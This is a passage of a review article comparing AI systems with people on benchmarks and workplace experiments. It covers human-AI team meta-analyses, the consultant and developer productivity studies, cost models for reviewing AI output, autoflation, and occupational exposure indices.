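On OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks such as editing files, the best agent's success rate rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of the human rate of about 72%. The people tested were computer science students who didn't know the software. Office workers who used those programs every day would probably have scored higher, so the gap between AI and a competent employee may be larger than six points.

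### Household work and driving

Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, while the best system in RLBench, a simulated environment for testing robot arms, succeeded 89.4% of the time. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't show how much harder it is for robots to work outside the laboratory, but real kitchens do contain unfamiliar objects in unpredictable places. Margondai and colleagues compare the robots with a human score of 100%, which they assumed because people do such chores routinely. A measured score would be lower, because people make mistakes, but still far above 12%.

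Machines have done much better at driving, a physical task that Autor and colleagues gave in 2003 as an example of work computers couldn't do. By 2025 Waymo's cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities, and Apollo Go in China had completed 11 million fully driverless rides. Stanford HAI describes the early safety records as promising. But the companies operate mostly where the weather is good, and remote staff can take over when a car gets stuck. A comparison with human drivers is fair only if it covers the same roads in the same weather.

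### Ordinary people, experts and the best

The table sorts these results by the people AI was compared with. A dash means that none of the comparisons above covers that group.

| Field | Ordinary people or non-specialists | Qualified people | The best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | AI ahead, 2025 | Tie, summer 2026 | Four professionals beat every bot, but bots took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, both in summer 2026 |
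| Mathematics | – | AI solved 9 of 10 problems that specialists had solved, October 2026 | Tie with the top Olympiad contestants, July 2026; AI solved some open problems, October 2026 |
| Graduate-level science questions | AI far ahead, 2025 | AI ahead, 2025 | – |
| Legal research | – | AI slightly ahead, 2025 | – |
| Diagnosis | – | AI far ahead, but the doctors couldn't look things up, 2025 | – |
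| Job interviews | – | AI ahead, 2025 | – |
| Persuasion | AI ahead if it had personal details, 2025 | – | – |
| Thinking of ideas | AI ahead, 2023 | – | People level or ahead, 2023 |
| Reading clocks | People far ahead, March 2026 | – | – |
| Operating a computer | People slightly ahead, early 2026 | – | – |
| Household tasks | People far ahead, 2026 | – | – |

Some cells are blank because the comparison would be pointless, such as AI against the average adult at research mathematics. Other blank cells matter a good deal. An employer replacing office staff needs to know how AI compares with experienced users of the software, not with students who have never seen it. For persuasion, the comparison matters most with professionals in sales, politics and court. The Microsoft study fills a cell but doesn't settle the comparison. A fairer test would let doctors use their usual references and include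 patients with common complaints.

Stanford HAI reports that AI scores 60% to 90% on tests of professional work in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. None of these tests is among the 11 benchmarks in its main chart comparing AI with people. A score of 80% on a tax test could be far above or far below an accountant's, and Mercor's study showed how risky it is to guess which.

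### The AI Index's percentage scale

Several groups have tried to combine all these results into one comparison. Stanford HAI uses the simplest method, which divides the best model's score on each benchmark in a given year by the human score, so 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people. By this measure, AI meets or exceeds people on long-running tests of image recognition, language and general knowledge, and has reached or approached human scores in graduate-level science and competition mathematics. In early 2026 it was still below human scores on computer use and on a test of repairing software. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts models against published human scores in a similar way.

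The weakness of this map is that its 100% line represents different groups of people on different tests. On OSWorld it is the students' score. On GPQA it is the 81.2% scored by subject experts, so a model that scores 93% is at 115% of the human level. The same model would be at 133% if the line were the 69.7% scored by the PhD-level experts OpenAI recruited to answer the same questions, and at 425% if it were the non-specialists' 21.9%.

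The accuracy score also makes it hard to see how much a person would still have to correct. Going from 81.2% to 93% cuts errors by more than half, from 18.8% of questions to 7%. Near the top of a test, error rates are the more useful comparison.

### The Rosetta Stone project

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and Google DeepMind built a scale that can compare models even if they never took the same test. They call it a Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks. It works much like the item-response theory that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, except that it rates whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In outline, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

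score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fit all these numbers at once to a large table of published scores. If model A beats model B on one test and B beats model C on another, the method can rank A above C.

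The resulting numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human scores from published studies to the table. It treated each group of people as another model.

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
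| Top performer | 4.53 |

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.54 and a slope of 1, for example, the expected scores are 50% for a domain expert, 57% for GPT-5 and 12% for an average human. GPT-5 is the strongest model in the table, so the project provides no direct evidence about the models of late 2026.

This ordering appears only because the lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks. When it used all of them, the average human came out more capable than the domain experts. The formula measures difficulty by how much models struggle, so common-sense tests that models failed for years count as hard. Ordinary people do well on those tests, so they get a high capability estimate. Researchers had tested the experts mostly on difficult science questions, where their scores were lower. No study had given ordinary people the hard science tests, so the data had no low science scores to lower their estimate.

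The lab kept the benchmarks, mainly technical and scientific, on which roughly the same tasks are hard for people and for AI. That is reasonable for comparing levels of technical expertise, but it excludes benchmarks where tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI, or the reverse. To see where AI is still worse than an ordinary person, a reader would have to look at the benchmarks the lab left out.

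The human data are also sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups. On one mathematics benchmark, the top performers' score of 90% comes from one three-time Olympiad gold medallist and the skilled generalists' score of 40% comes from one computer science PhD student, so a difference between two people looks like a difference between groups.

A commenter on the project objected that average humans and domain experts still have jobs, so AI can't have passed them. The lab replied that the result applies only to closed technical questions under test conditions, and that real experts had scored lower than the models on those questions. Both points are right. The group names cause the confusion, because "domain expert" suggests all of an expert's work.

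The lab projected that models would reach the top performers' level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, suggest this was too slow. Several teams totalling about 40 exceptional students and experts had together solved 35% of the problems in four and a half hours. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's October review of AI forecasts. The teams might have solved more with extra time, but few groups of people could get close to 94% in a working week.

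### Jaggedness profiles

Morris and colleagues favour keeping the fields separate. Their jaggedness profile charts the standardised scores behind their jaggedness index, with one bar for each task. A model that is equally bad at everything scores zero on the index, so the index is useful only alongside the model's average performance.

It is hard to choose what the bars in a profile should measure. They could show the abilities that psychologists measure, such as memory and reasoning. There are only ten to twenty of these, few enough for a chart, but a high score on memory may be a poor guide to whether a model can do a job. Practical skills mean more to an employer, but one European list has about 14,000 of them. The bars could also show the tasks people already give to AI, but that would leave out work people haven't yet tried to hand over.

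The larger obstacle is that most published comparisons in this field include only the average human score, and placing a model on the profile also requires the spread. ClockBench's human score is about 90%, for example, but without the spread we can't tell whether a model at 80% would be within the normal range of people or below nearly all of them. If experimenters published every participant's score, anyone could build a profile from their results.

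### Training data and familiarity

No single explanation fits every row of the table. The most common one is the amount of training data, and it has some support. Models learn from 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child encounters by the age of thirteen, according to Margondai and colleagues. They should therefore do best in the fields people have written the most about, such as mathematics, science and law.

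Corrêa and colleagues (2025), whose results Stanford HAI reprints, tested how much familiar wording helps GPT-5 solve planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a set order. GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 problems, and LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 204. When the researchers scrambled the descriptions to disguise the structure of the problems, LAMA still solved 204, but GPT-5 solved only 152. Familiar wording therefore accounted for about a quarter of GPT-5's successes.

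More data doesn't always fix a weakness. When Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks, the models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs or on clocks with distorted dials or thin hands. If a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way a hand pointed. Stanford HAI takes this as a sign that the problem is more one of combining visual cues than of too few examples. Hu et al. (2026), in *State Beyond Appearance*, also treat poor clock and dial reading as more than a data shortage, although they note that targeted training helps.

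### Answers that a program can check

If models do best where a program can check the answer, as METR's latest results suggested, they should be better at getting a proof right than at writing it clearly. First Proof is a good test of this idea because its referees scored the same solutions separately for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its solutions. ProofCouncil solved nine and cited adequately in seven, but a third of its answers received negative average marks for writing. Software can check many proofs, but it can't easily check whether a reader will follow them. The results fit this explanation, although referees may simply be harsher about writing, and they might have given many human papers low marks too.

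Machines do not win at every task that is easy to check. People led at reading clocks, where there is one right answer, and at putting away plates, where anyone can see whether the job is done. An easy check lets a developer train a model by trial and reward, but the developer still has to do the training. With robots, each trial also takes real time and can break something.

### Task length and the Project Euler study

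Task length explains little about the differences between fields. Reading a clock takes a person a few seconds, yet people were far better at it than AI in March 2026. An Olympiad paper takes hours, and AI now ties with the best contestants. Within one field, longer tasks are usually harder for AI, but how much harder is disputed.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested in 2025 that machines search for proofs less efficiently than people, so their search time grows much faster as problems get harder. If so, AI would win on easy problems because it is fast, and lose on hard ones. Holmes and Schmitt, who are also members of the ProofCouncil team, tested a version of this idea in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026). The Project Euler website publishes mathematical puzzles that usually require some programming, and records how long registered users take to solve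 each one after publication.

Holmes and Schmitt used 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 recent puzzles. They measured machine effort in tokens, the word fragments that a model generates, and counted the tokens from failed attempts as well as successful ones. A model that solves a puzzle once in four tries is charged for all four. They then fitted

machine effort = a × (human time)^b

The exponent b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 systems with usable data, whereas Gowers's suggestion implies that it is greater than 1. If b were 1.5, a puzzle that took people ten times as long would take a model about 32 times as many tokens. For GPT-5.4, b was 0.644, so such a puzzle took only about 4.4 times as many tokens, and the model's advantage on these puzzles grew with difficulty.

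One weakness in the study pushes b down. Holmes and Schmitt left out puzzles that a model solved less than half the time, because a single lucky success would distort the cost, but an inefficient search would show most clearly on those puzzles. When they lowered the cut-off to a quarter, GPT-5.4's b rose to 0.752, still below 1.

The human times are also rough. The website times solvers from when it publishes a puzzle, not from when they begin work, so the researchers used only the five fastest solvers, who had probably started immediately. Random error in those times would flatten the line, as it could in the MIT survey. If GPT-5.4's true b were 1, about a third of the variation in the recorded times (on a logarithmic scale) would have to be error. That is possible with five solvers per puzzle, so the study is stronger evidence against a b far above 1 than against a b of exactly 1.

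Effort matters, but the AI models still failed more often on longer puzzles. Holmes and Schmitt also tested a model in which an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Under this model, an AI that solves 80% of one-hour puzzles solves 41% (0.8⁴) of four-hour ones. This fitted the data moderately well. The best systems in April 2026 had a 50% time horizon of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours. Those hours are based on the fastest solvers' times, so the horizon would be longer if it were based on the times of ordinary skilled solvers.

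Together the results suggest that length matters within a field because a long solution gives the models more chances to go wrong. When they succeed, harder puzzles don't take them disproportionately more work. An employer who can check answers cheaply can therefore run the model again after a failure, and the total cost can still rise less than proportionally with the problem's difficulty.

### Seeing, moving and dealing with people

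Weak perception is the explanation that best fits the machines' losses. People were ahead at reading clocks, operating a computer and doing household tasks, which all depend on accurate sight or movement, as Moravec's paradox would predict. But the gap is closing quickly on screens, as the OSWorld and ARC-AGI-2 scores show, and much more slowly in real kitchens. Seeing may therefore be less of a barrier than acting on unfamiliar objects, where a mistake can't be undone.

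Dependence on other people explains less about where AI does poorly than it seems to. AI did well in job interviews and online debates, which are conversations with strangers. But these are short, have a known purpose, and don't require the AI to remember a colleague or win someone's trust over months. TheAgentCompany, a test with 175 tasks in a simulated software company where agents have to message coworkers, is closer to office life. The best agents completed about 30% of the tasks in 2024, according to Margondai and colleagues. But the tasks also involve browsing and programming, so the low score doesn't show that agents failed because they had to deal with coworkers, who were also simulated. Running the same tasks with and without the need to ask a colleague would separate the effect of that need from the difficulty of the other work.

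## When a machine's win justifies replacing the person

An employer may be right to keep a professional even when an AI does a task better. A person and an AI might do better together than either would alone. Somebody may also have to check the AI's work, and checking can cost far more than producing it. The contests described so far, in which each side works alone, measure neither the benefit of working together nor the cost of checking.

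### Pairs against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI beat people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

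The result depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger working alone. Where the person was stronger, the pair beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was stronger, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs, because the better of two measured averages is partly inflated by chance. But that bias alone would have produced losses in both groups, not only where the AI was stronger.

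One team ran the same experiment, with an equally accurate AI, on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The difference may come from how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. If their mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, exactly one of the two would be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right side in about 60% of these disagreements. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. By the same calculation, people picked the right side about 86% of the time on the birds. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That judgement mattered a great deal, because the person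 made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

The type of task made a clear difference, but showing people the AI's confidence or its reasons did not. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 when they had to create something. The gain on creative tasks could be chance because it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two types of task is unlikely to be.

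Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers, so the same researchers did a second review, this time of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them in the first review. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Excluding the outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

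AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this review. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. These checks are reassuring but small. A bigger weakness is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons (about 9%) included a measurement of the AI alone, so most published experiments can't show whether the person added anything. The review also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested are probably well behind current ones.

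In the newer review, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three such experiments, too few to tell whether dividing the work helped. The newer evidence is still weak. The experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways too, and the researchers tested many features at once, so the effect relative to the better partner (p = 0.031) could easily be due to chance.

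A person can also fail to get the AI's best work out of it. In the chatbot experiment by Chang and colleagues, people using GPT-4o on mathematics questions did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Some of them typed in only part of the question. Others caught the chatbot's mistakes, which were more common with the weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but when people used the models the gap was 9 points, or 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. Both models are old now, but a company that pays for a better model could still see a much smaller improvement than the difference in benchmark scores.

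### Consultants with GPT-4

The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name shows how the same tool can help and harm the same kind of worker. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. They used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version of the paper in March 2026.

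About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, from the first ideas to a marketing plan, in 18 small tasks that GPT-4 had handled well in advance trials. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% better. Consultants in the lower half on a preliminary task improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

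The other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the interview notes held details that changed the answer. The right answer came from 84.5% of the consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. On average, the AI groups were 19 points less accurate, though they finished 18% to 30% sooner. The training may have lowered accuracy by encouraging people to rely on the tool, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

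The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would mislead people, and adjusted it until it did. The 19 points therefore measure how much damage AI can do on one such task, not how often consultants face one. Current models may well solve this case. The consultants did this kind of work for a living and still didn't notice that the AI was wrong, and that finding is more likely to last.

Consultants who questioned or amended the AI's suggestions did better than those who accepted them, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025). But nobody assigned the consultants to be sceptical, so the sceptical ones may have been better consultants to begin with.

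A later experiment at the same firm is a clearer case of a person and a machine together outperforming either alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data-science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT, also running GPT-4, couldn't solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who already knew some programming matched professional data scientists on coding and statistics, but the group as a whole did not. Only 487 of the 986 consultants who enrolled submitted any work, so the measured gains could be too high or too low if different kinds of people dropped out of each group.

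### Developers who won't work without AI

The best-known result against AI assistance comes from a study of software developers. In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, Fortune reported, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR has since largely withdrawn this result as a description of current tools.

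METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks the true savings are larger, because the experiment lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

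Leaving a few tasks out of a study can greatly change the measured time saving from AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without it and two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

Some of this variation is visible in the tasks that remained in the experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, estimated that AI saved 6% of task time overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected it to shorten a lot. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. These figures can't correct for the missing tasks, and METR calls its own data only very weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

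Time per task is also becoming a poor measure. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Others chose different tasks because they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation with it.

The refusals also matter for replacement. Most employers of programmers now choose between an AI working alone and a person directing one, rather than between an AI and a person working without one. But METR's trial, like most in the 2026 review, has no group in which the AI worked alone.

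### What an uncaught mistake costs

Whether to let an AI do a task depends partly on cost. Suppose an employer has the AI do the task and pays a person to check the result and redo the work if the check finds a problem. The AI costs m and the check costs r every time, and having a person do the task costs H. The chance that the AI's work is good is p, the chance that the reviewer misses a bad result is q, and the loss from a mistake that gets through is L.

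| What happens | Chance | Cost on top of m + r |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's work is good | p | nothing |
| The work is bad and the reviewer notices | (1 − p)(1 − q) | H |
| The work is bad and the reviewer misses it | (1 − p)q | L |

Multiplying each cost by its chance and adding them up gives

expected cost = m + r + (1 − p)(1 − q)H + (1 − p)qL

Suppose the AI costs $5 per task, a reviewer's check $60 and a person $400. The AI's work is good 80% of the time, and the reviewer misses one bad result in ten. The AI and the check together cost $65. The reviewer sends back 18% of the work for a person to redo, which adds 0.18 × $400 = $72. Another 2% of the work is bad and gets through. If each of these mistakes costs $10,000, they add $200 per task, and the total is $337, less than the $400 for the person. If each costs $20,000, the total is $537. The two options cost the same when each mistake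 costs $13,150.

The AI's price matters much less here than how often the reviewer misses bad results. Making the AI free would save $5 per task, while cutting the reviewer's misses from one bad result in ten to one in twenty would save about $196 when L is $20,000.

The comparison so far is with a person who makes no serious mistakes. If the person makes one in 1% of tasks, with L at $20,000, the person's cost is $400 + $200 = $600. The AI route also becomes slightly more expensive, because people redo some of its tasks, but at $573 it is now cheaper. Reviewers can also reject good results, as people judging hotel reviews sometimes did when they overruled a correct AI. If the reviewer rejects one good result in ten, the extra work and the mistakes in it add $48, which brings the AI route to $621 and makes the person cheaper again.

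Each of these small, plausible changes reverses the answer. Experimenters who compare people with machines usually report something close to p. They rarely report how often reviewers miss bad work or reject good work, and an employer would need both figures.

### GDPval's savings estimate

Patwardhan and colleagues made a calculation of this kind for GDPval's 220 published tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Checking an AI's version takes 109 minutes and costs $86. In their main scenario, the expert asks the model for a deliverable, checks it, asks for another if it isn't good enough, and does the whole task only if every attempt fails. In another, the expert gives the model just one try. The table shows the cost of the expert working alone as a multiple of the cost in each scenario.

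| Model | Win rate | Ignoring checks | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A GPT-5 attempt costs about 76 cents, or 1/474 of the $361 it costs to have an expert do the task. If the expert tries the model once, checks the work at a cost of $86, and redoes the 61% of tasks the model doesn't win, the average cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, a saving of 15%. With repeated tries, the saving is 39%. Using GPT-4o loses money because the expert has to reject seven drafts out of eight, and the checking costs more than the good draft saves. At these prices, a model has to produce good work about 24% of the time to break even, which is the $86 cost of checking divided by the expert's $361.

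Even a perfect model's work would need checking in both scenarios, which limits the saving. If every draft were good, an expert working alone would cost only 4.2 times as much as using the model and checking its draft. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% would put that ratio at about 2.6 for one try, if checking still cost $86. Better models would then save little more unless checking also got cheaper.

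The estimate is too low in some respects. It counts a draft as good only if graders preferred it to the professional's, although many losing drafts were usable. It also charges the full price of the task for repairs that might take an hour, and leaves out both the time firms spend reviewing people's work and the chance that this work is bad. The median wages probably understate what such experienced experts earn, but higher wages would raise the cost of checking as well as the cost of the work.

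In other respects the estimated saving is too high. The figures for repeated tries assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, but METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on some tasks and succeeded every time on others. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which is L in the rule above. Graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, or 1.8% of all its work. If reviewers missed one in ten of those, and each missed one cost the firm $30,000, the average loss would be about $55 per task, as much as the whole saving from trying GPT-5 once.

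### Autoflation

The Remote Labor Index has its own measure of savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation. It tracks the price of a fixed bundle of freelance projects in the way a consumer price index tracks a basket of groceries. For each project the researchers take whichever is cheaper, the freelancer's price or the cost of the cheapest AI that completed it:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, AI) / Σ H

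Autoflation counts the AI's cost as infinite when it fails a project, so the freelancer's price still applies. Suppose a bundle has projects worth $100, $200 and $700, and an AI completes only the second one, for $10. The bundle now costs $810 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 19%.

Autoflation was close to zero in 2025. Even if no two agents had completed the same project, their successful projects would have been worth $6,626 of the $143,991 total, so autoflation was at most 4.6%. It must be much higher now that the best agent completes 41% of the projects, but how much higher depends on which projects it completes.

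Autoflation includes the price of the cheapest success after evaluators have identified it, but not the cost of failed attempts or of checking which projects the AI has completed. A client has to pay for every attempt and check every result. Suppose each project costs $200, an attempt costs $50 and a check costs $20. The success rates below are close to those of the best agents in July and November 2026.

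| Projects the AI completes | Autoflation | Change in the client's real cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 12% | 19% higher |
| 41% | 31% | 6% lower |

At the lower rate, the index would show falling prices even though a client who tried the AI on everything paid more than before. The client breaks even at a success rate of 35%.

For human work, the formula uses the prices freelancers charged at the time, mostly within the five years before the study and not adjusted for inflation. Today's prices are probably higher, which would make the formula understate the AI's savings. The bundle also excludes projects that need conversation with the client, where AI might save nothing. Autoflation is therefore best read as the saving available to someone who already knows what the AI can do. Clients could get closer to that saving as they learn which projects to hand over.

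### When a person's check adds nothing

Both estimates assume that somebody checks the AI's work or has already done so. An employer could also use the work unchecked, which costs m + (1 − p)L. Subtracting one cost from the other shows that a check is worth paying for only if

r < (1 − p)(1 − q)(L − H)

The right side is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad result, multiplied by what catching it saves. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the other figures are the same as in the first example, a $60 check pays for itself when a mistake costs more than about $730. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the mistake has to cost more than about $7,070, or more than $12,400 if the reviewer also misses half of the bad results. The check may then be a waste of money for a social media post or a first draft but still essential for a tax filing.

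Reviewers probably miss more of a model's mistakes as it improves, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare mistakes and the remaining ones may be harder to see. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had graders who didn't know the right answer score the brand recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness. Recommendations from consultants with AI scored 18% to 25% higher than those from consultants without it. The advantage held among the wrong recommendations, so a manager would have found the bad advice more convincing because of the AI.

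A reviewer who is worse at the task than the AI and can change its answers may make the result worse, as with the hotel reviews. A reviewer who can only flag a result for a second opinion does less damage. On tasks where Mercor's accountants averaged 37%, Claude was right 20 times out of 20, so they would have had nothing to correct. But 20 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of 14%, and at that rate a $60 check would be worth paying for even if a mistake cost only $900. An employer therefore needs a much longer record to drop the check than to start using the AI.

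A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI on average can still be useful. Vaccaro and her co-authors cite radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful. A radiologist who makes more mistakes than the AI overall might still catch the few AI errors that would kill a patient. Average accuracy alone doesn't show whether real reviewers do this. Where a program can do the checking, as with many proofs and some code, r falls almost to zero and the argument for a human check is weaker, though somebody still has to make sure the program tests for the right thing.

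Sorting the tasks beforehand can save more money than having a person check the AI's work on all of them. Suppose the AI's 80% success rate is really 95% on four fifths of the tasks and 20% on the rest, and a mistake costs $10,000. If the AI does every task and a person checks it, the average cost per task is still $337. If the employer gives the hard fifth straight to a person and the rest to the AI, with a check, each of the AI's tasks costs $133 and the average falls to about $186. This may be why dividing the work seems to help pairs of people and AI. It also changes which people an employer needs, because they do only the hard fifth and the checking. Margondai and colleagues argue that firms should redesign what they ask of the person in the loop, and dividing tasks by difficulty is one way to do that.

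The saving depends on knowing which tasks are hard for the AI. A firm can find out by testing the person, the AI and the two together on its own work, but the results will go out of date. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one model, one kind of task and one group of users.

Workers may not learn a tool's limits just by using it. After the data-science experiment, Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants to predict which problems ChatGPT could solve. Those who had just used it for hours predicted less accurately than those who hadn't, and were more likely to overestimate it.

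## From task results to forecasts of lost jobs

An employer deciding whether to hand a task to an AI needs to know how often the AI succeeds, what checking its work costs and how much damage a mistake does. A forecaster has to answer the same questions for thousands of untested tasks, then predict what firms and customers will do with the savings. The calculation usually has six steps, each adding an assumption.

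| Step | Typical assumption |
|---|---|
| Task result | AI will do as well at work as it did in the test, or as well as a rater expects |
| Share of tasks affected | Untested tasks resemble the tested or rated ones, and a list of tasks describes the whole job |
| Share worth automating | Firms will adopt AI wherever it costs less than a person |
| Cost saving | The savings found in a few experiments apply to all the affected work |
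| Output | Firms pass the savings on, and customers buy more when prices fall |
| Employment | The tasks left over still add up to somebody's job |

Forecasters multiply many of these quantities together, so errors compound. If four of them are each 1.5 times too high, the result is about five times too high.

### Ratings in place of tests

Most forecasts of lost jobs don't start from tests of AI. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used experts' judgements to estimate how easily computers could take over each of 702 US occupations, and put 47% of US jobs at high risk. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks within each occupation instead, the share at high risk fell to between 9% and 14% across the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The estimate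 fell because they analysed tasks rather than whole occupations, without any new evidence about machines.

Felten, Raj and Seamans came closer to using tests. They linked published advances in AI to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, such as written comprehension, but someone still has to judge which abilities each advance supports.

The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, are now the usual starting point. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if the model would also need other software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. The main result is that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Exposure Scores*).

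The score of 0.5 for tasks that need new software is a convention, since no data can settle how much credit to give for software that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a job has ten tasks that take equal time. A model alone could speed up three of them, four would need new software, and AI can't help with the other three. The job is 30% exposed if the software-dependent tasks count for nothing, 50% if they count for half and 70% if they count in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, re-rated all of O\*NET with seven newer models and found that the comparison with the 2023 scores depended on this choice. One version of their index had fewer exposed workers than the original when software-dependent tasks counted for half, but more when they counted for nothing.

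Another approach is to count what people already use AI for. Anthropic (2026) matched conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks, and found that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the observed tasks as feasible. But some tasks rated feasible did not appear in the data. Authorising drug refills has the top rating, for example, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it. Pharmacies may have legal or technical reasons for that, so low usage doesn't prove that a rating is wrong.

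Usage data can't fully check the ratings either, because Anthropic's index gives a zero to any task that the 2023 ratings ruled out, however much people use Claude for it. Mouchel and colleagues point out this circularity. They also found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match had a usage score above zero. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) recommends treating the two measures as complements, since usage shows what workers do with AI and ratings estimate what they could do.

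### How much the indices disagree

Two indices can disagree about which jobs are most exposed, or about how much exposure there is. Schaal reports a correlation of 0.31 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship) between Felten's index and one that Michael Webb built by comparing job descriptions with patents. Schaal's own scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but do not correlate positively with indices from before large language models. A forecaster who chose an index in 2019 would therefore have warned largely different people from one who chose in 2024.

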